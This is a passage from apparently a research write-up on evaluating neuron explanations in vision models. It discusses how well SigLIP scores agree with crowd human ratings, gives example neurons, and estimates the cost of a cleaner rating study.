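SigLIP's scores look good enough for choosing between methods that differ widely. They are much weaker evidence for the size of a lead, especially when one of the methods was fitted with SigLIP, and the crowd study provides little evidence about whether they are right for any particular neuron. The best average correlation in the human study was only about 0.2. Individual neurons varied widely, from a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to both trains and invertebrates to a ViT-B/16 neuron that seems to respond only to mountain goats and their relatives and has a correlation above 0.5.

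Researchers could run a cleaner test by sampling by activation alone, using the uniform prior and including the version of Linear Explanations fitted with dataset labels. In the ten-neuron test, ratings combined with the uniform prior were the most accurate option above roughly 1,000 ratings per label. At the rates in this study, that many ratings would cost $4 per label, or $4,000 for 1,000 labels, although sampling without SigLIP would probably require somewhat more ratings.
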